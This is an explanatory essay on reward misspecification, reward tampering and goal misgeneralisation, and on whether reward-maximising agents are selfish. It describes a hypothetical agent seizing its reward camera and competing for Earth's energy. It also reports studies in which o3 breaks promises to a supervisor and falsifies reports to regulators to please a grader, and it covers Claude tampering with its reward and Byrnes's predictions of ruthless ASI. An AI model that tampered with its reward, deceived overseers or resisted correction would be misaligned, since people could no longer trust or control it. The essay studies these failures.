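In the top row, the designer can leave out the kitchen because it is worth no more than either of the other rooms. In the next row, the two omitted rooms together are worth more than the remaining one. The same test applies to the neighbour's welfare. Leaving it out is safe only if no gain in wood can come with a larger loss to her.

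The safe cases disappear if the robot can also act at random. In the top row, for example, suppose one policy cleans the attic 10% of the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first scores 0.1 on the proxy and the second scores 0, but their true values are 0.1 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite MDP. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is indifferent between all policies. The reason is that the expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state:

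$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Two linear functions resemble two tilted planes above the same floor. Unless they slope in exactly the same direction, a person walking on the floor can find a direction in which one plane rises and the other falls. Small changes in a policy's probabilities make such steps possible. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because those sets still leave room to move in every direction. With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward always exists.

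This result covers far more environments than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but it does not show how large the harm is. A single conflict makes a pair of reward functions hackable, even if the true loss is tiny or training would never find the policy involved. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, yet the existence of such a policy would count against its reward function.

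*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a bound on the loss. Let $G_S(\pi)$ be a policy's value under the specified reward and $G_H(\pi)$ its value to people. If they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available policy, then the policy $\pi_S$ that maximises $G_S$ satisfies

$$\max_{\pi} G_H(\pi) - G_H(\pi_S) \le 2\varepsilon$$

The specified reward can overrate the chosen policy by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$, so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$. If the neighbour's lean-to is worth only 5 logs, the specified and true values differ by at most 5, so the loss cannot exceed 10, and it is actually 4.

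The bound requires the difference between the reward and total welfare to be small for every policy the agent could choose, not just for those the designer has tested. In the land example, the difference is at most 2.20 when the neighbour keeps between one and nine units, but it grows without limit as her share approaches zero, where the agent's optimum lies.

### Rewarding means as if they were ends

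A reward function can also cause harm by including something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines reward functions that credit steps towards a goal as if those steps were valuable in themselves. Its example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can take the intermediate step again. It can stay at the intermediate step indefinitely.

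Suppose $M = 20$ and the agent has a 1% chance per attempt of leaving the ordinary state. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives 1 point for being in the intermediate state, hoping to encourage progress. Under this proxy reward, completing the cycle earns 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent stays there, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Even a bonus of 0.2 points, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

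For this three-state example, Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy that mixes the true reward with the value of each state, meaning how much reward a good policy can expect from there. They prove that however small the share of value, the agent does as badly as possible if $M$ is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can mistakenly mix value into the reward, because people choose partly by what they expect to happen next.

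Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which, unlike in the previous example, the harm falls on a person. An AI therapist treats a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking the patient to resist a compulsion, at first for a minute and then for longer. If the therapist earns reward for each short success, it may repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-meaning provider to notice and fix this fault. They have not proved their theorem for environments this complex, but they expect trouble where the agent can rarely return to the real goal and can easily repeat a step on the way.

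### Cases outside the theorems

Many effects on other people do not compete with the task. An agent that grows wood gains nothing by stopping its neighbour from singing, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives no reason to expect that it will. The agent might still disturb her by accident, or when choosing between actions that produce equal amounts of wood. However, more things compete with the task as the agent becomes able to affect more of the world. Russell argues, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources because they help it to succeed. If the agent could sell the neighbour's house to buy more land, letting her keep it would compete with growing wood.

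Weak optimisers may never raise their reward far enough to cause serious harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would hardly ever write a change that the operators accepted. A highly capable agent rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing safety tests might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. The grid would have fewer small outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

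They prove that, in a broad class of such environments, a reward function that is safe for a very capable agent would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. They assume that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about outcomes of other kinds, which probably makes the task look harder than it is. They also prove that a sufficiently constrained agent can do better than the starting point even with a crude reward. In practice, developers constrain agents by stopping training early or penalising movement away from a reference policy.

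*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. In the land example that point is five units, but a designer who measured only wood could not find it. A designer who also monitored the neighbour could notice her decline and intervene, if the agent moved slowly enough.

In a narrow environment, the designer may be able to specify everything that matters. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position can express a player's preferences exactly. A chess program that can only move pieces also cannot take anyone's property. Amodei and colleagues expect systems that only make recommendations to have less potential for harm than systems that control industrial processes directly, though a ranking program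 that reaches millions of people can still have large effects.

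## Is a reward-maximising agent selfish?

Most people would call a person who tore down a neighbour's shelter for one extra log selfish. The argument for applying the same word to every reward maximiser, whatever its task, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A reward maximiser acts only to raise its own reward.
2. Anyone who acts only to raise their own reward is self-interested.
3. Therefore, every reward maximiser is self-interested.

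The conclusion follows only if "own reward" means the same thing in both premises. In premise 1, it means the number in an MDP that guides the agent's choices, so the premise is true by definition. That number need not benefit the agent. Premise 2 sounds true because a person's rewards, such as pay, comfort and pleasure, benefit whoever gets them.

An agent is self-interested in the formal sense if it acts to maximise its own reward function, whatever that function rewards. It is self-interested in the substantive sense if it values its own benefit for its own sake and anyone else's only as a means to its own. Every reward maximiser is self-interested in the formal sense, but people use "selfish" to mean self-interested in the substantive sense.

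Premise 1 is also weaker than it sounds, because it specifies only which policy the agent follows. An agent can "act to raise its own reward" without representing reward at all. The can-collecting robot's finished policy, for example, could be a table that lists one action for each battery level, and the program that runs this table need not represent reward anywhere.

### An agent that works for its neighbour

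Suppose the agent has a third option. Under Plan C, it brings home only 60 logs and spends the rest of its time mending the neighbour's roof, which is worth 30 logs to her.

| Plan | Logs brought home | Neighbour's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 101 | −500 |
| C | 60 | +30 |

An agent rewarded for logs takes Plan B. If the designer instead sets the reward equal to the neighbour's gain or loss, the agent takes Plan C, giving up 41 logs to provide her with a benefit worth 30. That is a bigger sacrifice than it would make if it counted her logs and its own equally, because it would then take Plan A, which has the higher total. Yet it maximises its own reward just as strictly as the first agent. Anyone who accepts premise 2 in the formal sense has to call this agent self-interested too.

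Researchers have used ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms to train agents that consider others' interests. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), an agent that handed out resources used Q-learning to maximise the future choices open to the agents that needed them. It did as well as an agent that lost a point whenever one of the others tried to consume a resource and failed. In *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), negotiating agents rewarded only for their own score learned to maximise it, while agents whose reward also depended on whether the deal was optimal overall learned to take the other side's priorities into account.

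The same algorithm can also produce something closer to spite. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two simulated refineries that use Q-learning to bid for pollution permits. The researchers changed only the reward function. The refineries learned to collude when the reward was their joint profit, but when each was rewarded for its own profit minus its rival's, they kept bidding against each other and the average permit price eventually fluctuated around $550. A refinery with the second reward would accept a $10 loss to cost its rival $20, which a purely selfish one would not.

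Formal self-interest may apply to almost anything that has goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines a conjecture by Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, that maximising expected cumulative reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience cannot express every possible ranking of behaviours. But where the conjecture holds, a designer can write altruistic goals as a reward function as easily as selfish ones, so we can't tell which kind an agent has just from knowing that it maximises its reward.

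### Does the agent have a benefit of its own?

The agent that gathers wood for itself may be substantively self-interested, even if the one that mends roofs is not. That depends on what would count as a benefit to the wood-gathering agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main theories of self-interest. On preference accounts, a person's interest lies in getting what she desires. On hedonism, it lies in pleasure, and on objective accounts, it lies in states such as knowledge or virtue that are valuable whether or not she desires them.

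Under objective accounts, a pile of somebody else's firewood is unlikely to be good for the agent. Under hedonism, the logs would be good for it only if the reward felt pleasant, and nothing in the mathematics implies that it does. Preference accounts look more promising for the argument, since one could say that the agent "desires" logs. But if satisfying any desire counts as self-interest, the roof-mending agent is self-interested too. For this reason, philosophers often restrict these accounts to self-regarding desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire for my own pleasure is clearly self-regarding and a desire for the welfare of others clearly is not. Where to draw the line between them is controversial, and a desire for logs in a designer's woodshed does not clearly fall on either side.

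The wood-gathering agent would also sacrifice itself for one more log. If Plan D brings home 102 logs but wrecks the agent on the last step, when its task is over anyway, the agent takes Plan D. Russell's coffee robot does protect itself, but only because it still has coffee to fetch.

Whether an agent seeks or avoids its own destruction can depend on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 paper on idealised agents, treats death as equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever, which makes it the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. For example, suppose an agent expects 0.6 points per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that staying alive is worth 6. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −4 while death is still worth 0, so the agent now seeks death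 instead of avoiding it.

The wood-gathering agent therefore meets only half of the definition of substantive self-interest. It gives no weight to its neighbour's benefit, as the definition requires, but it also gives no weight to its own. "Selfish" fits if it means oblivious to the effect on others, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use it, but "indifferent" is more exact.

### The dispute over human egoism

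Philosophers have debated a very similar argument about people. Psychological egoism is the theory that everyone is ultimately after their own benefit. Joel Feinberg, whose 1958 essay *Psychological Egoism* is a standard criticism of the theory, takes its most common version to be the one Jeremy Bentham apparently held, in which the only ultimate motive is a desire for one's own pleasure. May's (2011) encyclopedia article, also titled *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who rescues Jim from a burning office building. Pam is risking her life, so it would be odd to suggest that she is after her own benefit, but the egoist holds that she is, whether she knows it or not.

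One argument for egoism starts from the fact that people act on their own desires. According to lecture notes from MIT, this fact concerns only whose desires they are, and an egoist who means no more than this has made the theory trivially true. The interesting question is what people desire. The notes also cite Joseph Butler, an English bishop who published his sermons on human nature in 1726. He observed that actions like revenge are typically not egoistic. A man who ruins himself to destroy an enemy is acting on his own desire, but he isn't looking after himself. Feinberg draws the same distinction. Whatever a motive's origin, he writes, "what it aims at determines whether or not it is selfish" (quoted in Hauptli's *Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"*).

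The same point applies to premise 2. A reward function belongs to an agent because of where it is located, whatever it rewards. The roof-mending agent's reward is its own but is given for roof-mending, just as Pam's desire is her own but is for saving Jim.

Another argument for egoism is that people help others for the satisfaction it brings them. Feinberg retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln stops to rescue some pigs, then insists that he did it selfishly because he would have had no peace of mind otherwise. Feinberg answers that Lincoln could feel satisfied only because he already cared about the pigs. He also borrows William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout its voyage, though nobody concludes that burning coal is the purpose of the voyage.

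The analogy with Lincoln weakens here because his concern for the pigs came before his satisfaction, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward comes first. Sutton and Barto write that without rewards there could be no values, and that the only purpose of estimating values is to get more reward. A newly built agent has no concern for pigs, and if it learns to rescue them, it does so because rescues were followed by reward. Feinberg's reply to Lincoln therefore does not apply, or at least not in the same form, and a defender of the self-interest argument can suggest that the agent rescues pigs merely as a means to reward.

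The comparison also fails on testability. Lander University's *Ethics*, a course text, argues that the claim that everyone acts from self-interest is either false or meaningless. An egoist can protect the theory from any counterexample by supposing a hidden selfish motive after the event, but then the theory no longer predicts anything. The claim that an artificial agent maximises its specified reward does make predictions, because the designer writes the reward function down beforehand and anyone who reads it can work out that the wood-gathering agent will choose Plan B. Formal self-interest therefore helps predict what an agent will do, although the word "self-interest" adds nothing to the prediction.

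### When the signal becomes the goal

The argument that the agent is selfish is much stronger if the agent values the reward signal itself, rather than the logs or the mended roof that the signal is supposed to track. The signal is something that happens to the agent, so wanting it resembles wanting one's own pleasure. Since every reinforcement learning agent receives a reward signal, the conclusion could apply to all of them, including those rewarded for helping others.

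In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse what an agent could gain by interfering with its reward. They distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A physical process links the two, usually a program on a nearby computer, with sensors that supply its data and perhaps a way for people to update it. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Rewriting the program can meet both conditions.

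"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" uses the running example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and three rocks, and the agent can change the program that computes its reward so that rocks add points and diamonds subtract them. If it does the task as intended, it gets 1 point per step once the diamond is in the goal area. If it changes the program and pushes in the three rocks instead, it gets 3. An agent that maximises the program's output will make the change if it has enough time left to gain from it.

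Everitt and colleagues also describe designs that remove this goal. In one, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function. The current function assigns −3 to three rocks and 1 to the diamond, so the agent leaves the program alone. It is still a reward maximiser in the formal sense, but it does not aim to increase the reward signal itself. However, it might resist a correction that its designer wanted to make, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering.

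A desire for the reward signal would be self-regarding, but satisfying it might not do the agent any good. Everitt and colleagues recall a 1950s experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that rewarding an agent for something thoroughly unselfish would not be enough to avoid the problem. Cohen and Hutter explain the idea in The Decoder with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and chooses actions to maximise it.

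The agent can form two hypotheses that fit its experience so far. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, whatever the box displays, and learns that its reward equals the number the camera sees.

To see when the test is worthwhile, suppose that the box usually displays 0.6 and that the test wastes one step's reward. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the camera hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, the agent can leave the paper in place and gain 0.4 on every later step, so it should run the test if

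$$p \times \frac{0.4\,\gamma}{1 - \gamma} > 0.6$$

A probability of about 1.5% is enough when $\gamma = 0.99$, but when $\gamma = 0.5$ the test is never worthwhile, because the agent gives too little weight to the future.

After the test, the state of the world matters to the agent only where it might affect the camera. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to go on reducing the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person disturbs the camera. More energy can always reduce that risk a little further, so a sufficiently powerful agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth, as in the land example, but to protect the camera rather than to get wood.

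The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in a forum post, *AI x risk greater than 35 mostly based on a recent peer*. Most of the ways in which they could fail come from the same post:

| Assumption about an advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | It succeeds at a task such as chess without asking where reward comes from |
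| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its designers make it pessimistic, or keep it close to human behaviour |
| It has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis | It has only ever seen chessboards, so a world with cameras is a needless complication |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It plans only for the near future, or has stopped learning |
| It can probably do whatever theory cannot rule out | Its designers seal it in a room together with its operator |
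| It can beat a weaker player at any game that it is possible to win | No agent ever becomes that capable |

Cohen predicts that most advanced agents will satisfy all six assumptions unless their designers take care to avoid it, because the alternatives tend to make agents less useful. But several of the assumptions describe choices that designers could make differently, so an interest in the reward signal is not inherent in reward maximisation. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents a reinforcement learner designed to lack this interest. Under a formal assumption, the agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no incentive to change that world.

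A commenter on Cohen's post objected that an agent might chase a high score for some further reason, as people do when they play video games. Cohen replied that the reason doesn't affect the analysis, just as we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wanted to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. This defends the prediction well, but it weakens the link with selfishness. An agent might seize the camera because it wanted the signal for its own sake, or to stop people from giving it new goals. Both agents would be dangerous, but only the first might be self-interested in the substantive sense.

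### A crude utilitarian?

Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of AI, argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) that a reinforcement learning agent reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by how much pleasure it produces. The utilitarian uses pleasure and pain as signals of what is good and picks the act with the best expected results, and the agent does the same with reward. Roff adds that utilitarianism is not a form of egoism, because it holds people to a good that exists outside themselves, much as the reward comes from outside the agent.

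The agent resembles a utilitarian in that it maximises, but utilitarianism also requires counting everybody's welfare equally. A utilitarian in the woods would count the neighbour's loss and choose Plan A, whereas the wood-gathering agent's reward does not include that loss. Roff's illustration also leaves out other people's welfare. She imagines someone who jumps a queue because it brings her more pleasure and she thinks her time is worth more. A utilitarian would have to count the time of the people behind her, so the queue-jumper reasons more like an egoist. Elsewhere Roff acknowledges that the design of the reward function determines which values an agent serves.

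Her comparison is more useful as a warning about unselfish agents. If the shelter contained 600 usable logs and were still worth 500 to the neighbour, even an agent that gave her welfare full weight would pull it down. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected to such trade-offs. Roff suggests that AI researchers borrow one of the philosophers' remedies and constrain what an agent may do, however good the expected total.

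### Selfishness through competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) also predicts selfish AI, but his argument doesn't depend on reward. He argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development as companies and armed forces compete.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend anything. In this sense, a lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish, and an AI that takes over somebody's job often is too. Natural selection requires only that agents vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions because developers build many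 different systems and copy the successful ones.

Suppose that wood companies copy agents in proportion to the logs they bring home, and that 1 agent in 100 follows Plan B while the rest follow Plan A. The Plan B agents then leave 1% more copies in each generation. After $n$ generations, the ratio of Plan B agents to Plan A agents is

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.01^{\,n}$$

and it reaches one to one after about 460 generations. For animals that would take centuries or longer, but Hendrycks expects that generations of AI could eventually pass within minutes. The calculation is the same whether the agents maximise reward or follow a fixed rule that nobody thought about. It also explains why he doesn't expect a few careful developers to solve the problem, since others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs.

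Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms by which altruism evolves in nature would protect people from AI. Animals help those who can repay them, but people would soon have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to humans.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that breeding satisfies the same three conditions. Their main comparison is with dogs, many of which people have bred to be meek and obedient. They argue that selection produces selfish creatures when it is blind, but so far people decide which AI systems to copy, and they can select against selfishness. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied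 themselves and competed without human control would be a grave danger. Boudry later wrote in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that natural selection is at least a proven way of producing selfish creatures, whereas the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions.

Boudry and Friederich's reply works best for traits that the breeders care about. They point out that air travel became safer in a competitive market, partly because passengers prefer airlines that don't crash. But those passengers are customers who would be in the crash themselves. The neighbour in the example doesn't buy wood from the companies, and if their customers look only at the price, deliberate selection will spread Plan B as surely as blind selection would. Their other example, nuclear power, suggests that safety standards and regulation could protect her, because in that industry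 they also covered people who were not customers.

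## Does training with a reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

Training, like breeding, keeps whatever behaviour scored well. An agent trained with a reward need not care about reward, just as a sheepdog descended from prize-winners need not care about prizes. The calculations about the wood-gathering agent are for an ideal reward maximiser, and whether they apply to a trained agent depends on what it learned in training.

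### What one update does

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The policy is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, written $\theta$ (theta). The agent acts, the designer's program computes the return, and the training program changes the numbers slightly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

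The last factor is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the chosen action more likely. The baseline $b$ is often the average return so far, and $\alpha$ (alpha) sets the step size. An action becomes more likely if the return that followed it was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

Suppose the wood-gathering agent's policy has only two numbers, one for each plan:

$$\Pr(B) = \frac{e^{\theta_B}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

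Both $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ start at 0, so the agent is equally likely to choose either plan at first. Let $\alpha = 1$ and the baseline $b = 100.5$. On the first trip, the agent chooses Plan B and brings home 101 logs, half a log above the baseline. The update raises $\theta_B$ by 0.25 and lowers $\theta_A$ by 0.25, which raises the probability of Plan B to 62%. On the next trip, the agent chooses Plan A and brings home 100 logs, half a log below the baseline. This makes Plan A less likely and raises the probability of Plan B to 75%. Neither update includes the neighbour's loss.

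The agent can learn to pull down the shelter in this way without any concept of reward. The training program uses the return as a multiplier but doesn't give it to the policy as an input. After training, the designer could delete the reward function and the agent would pull down the shelter just as often.

An update also strengthens whatever else the agent did before the reward came. If it turned left at a gate on its way to the shelter, turning left there becomes more likely too. Over many trips these accidental effects cancel out, but training cannot separate two things that always occur together. If every shelter in training had a red roof, the agent might learn to attack red roofs.

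### Turner's objection

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against assuming that agents want reward. A passage quoted in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* describes reward as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network". On this view, reward shapes how the agent makes decisions but need not become something the agent wants.

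Turner argued that the definition of reinforcement learning does not make reward the trained agent's goal. He predicted that agents trained with policy gradients would not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. An update can strengthen the thought "this will get me more points" only if that thought already influences what the agent does. He reasoned that an agent knows nothing about points early in training and will have other goals by the time it learns about them. People likewise come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

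The reply that quotes him accepts the claim but proposes a narrower version, that current training methods do not *necessarily* produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. The narrower version is easier to defend, but it leaves open how often these methods produce such a system.

Turner's prediction does not cover agents that plan. A planner learns to predict the next states and rewards, and before acting it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total:

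$$\max_{a_0, \ldots, a_k} \; \sum_{i=0}^{k} \gamma^i\, \hat{r}(\hat{s}_i, a_i)$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ and $\hat{r}$ are the predicted states and rewards. Predicted reward is then part of every decision. A planner that knows logs earn points, and sees a log in a shelter wall, may pull down the first shelter it meets. A policy-gradient agent would normally have to stumble on the idea or carry over a habit from something similar. Q-learning falls in between, since the agent compares estimates of return but does not look ahead. The argument about the box and the camera concerns planners.

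### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent trained with a correct reward function can still learn a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. The levels varied, but during training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

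The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what the reward specified. The agents did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

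The network had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right and went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Neither part had learned to value the coin, and each had learned a different substitute, since a planner that relied on the estimate would have stopped at the wall.

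An experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, makes it harder to believe that the agents wanted reward but were mistaken about where to find it. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, gaining points for a correct visit and losing points for a wrong one. In training, a partner often showed it the correct order, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and kept losing points, although its past rewards were among its inputs. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

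Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to chop down trees. The trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to cut fewer when they are scarce. Once the agent became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Until few trees were left, chopping better had always earned more reward, so the reward had not favored chopping sustainably over chopping as fast as possible.

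Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of these cases were designed to produce the failure, so the cases don't show how common it is. But they show that an accurate reward may not be enough to protect the neighbour. For example, a designer might subtract 500 points whenever the agent wrecks a shelter, but if every shelter in training was made of wood, the agent might learn to spare wooden buildings and still tear down a tent.

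### Language models that already know about reward

Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed agents that begin as language models. In a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdrew part of his argument. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it can already have thoughts about reward that an update could strengthen. Some of that text describes clever AIs as seeking reward, and the model might come to act like them.

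He still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a model into a reward optimiser, by which he means a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its Claude model towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering, but a model could care about reward and earn it without tampering. A model's statement that it wants a higher reward doesn't settle the matter either, because the model may only mean that it wants to do well at the task.

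One commenter on the post suggested that OpenAI's model o3 wants to "solve the task", where "the task" is closer to what the reward measures than to what people intended. Another asked why it matters whether a model wants reward or merely does whatever scores well. The two kinds of model may look the same in ordinary use, but they behave differently when their beliefs about what earns reward change.

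*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports the strongest experiment so far to use this difference. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They wanted to know how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the program that scores its work.

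They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The contrast matters because a model trained only on what the grader wanted might infer that everyone wanted the same thing.

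In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then do a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. It broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader rather than the leadership in both cases, and the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Without any documents, it broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case, so most of the change came from the documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, had similar results.

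The researchers also used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, the differences in influence changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later versions of the model had simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

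To check the method, the team tested it on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 without that training. In another, it rose only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, also describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. The model answered 4 after a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

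The trend comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the extra training may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward seeking if it pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification, so their result shows that the model acted on beliefs about reward, but not that reward was its final goal. The result is compatible with Turner's prediction, because Turner's test also requires the model to try to influence the reward signal itself.

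Evidence also comes from inside models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader without saying so in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning uses an internal estimate, already present in models, of how well they are doing relative to their goals. Researchers trained models in a maze and recorded the pattern of internal activity on punished runs. Adding that pattern during unrelated tasks made the models describe themselves more negatively. A model could have such an estimate without acting to raise it, so this is weaker evidence of reward seeking than the broken promises.

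### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

An agent can be ruthless without wanting reward. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal when that helps it, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies, unless somebody invents a way to prevent this.

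Byrnes begins with an AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences. It would have almost no chance of succeeding by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is that the AI wants the future to go a certain way and searches for actions that bring this about, which he calls consequentialism (not the ethical theory). The other is imitation, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it.

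Byrnes argues that search is ruthless by default because its purpose is to find whatever means work best. An AI that maximises the probability that a person is happy might drug that person by force. He expects that rewarding honesty would similarly teach an AI not to get caught lying. He considers imitation safer because most of the people an AI copies are not ruthless. He believes that today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, by learning to predict human text, and little from the reinforcement learning that follows.

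To become superintelligent, however, an AI would have to go far beyond anything in human data. Byrnes expects that language models won't be able to do this, and that developers will build superintelligence by another method that relies on search. If language models can do it, he thinks it will be because developers have given them the full power of search. He predicts that the AI will be ruthless in either case.

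The step from search to ruthlessness is the wood-gathering argument again, and the objections in the comments are mostly about the other steps.

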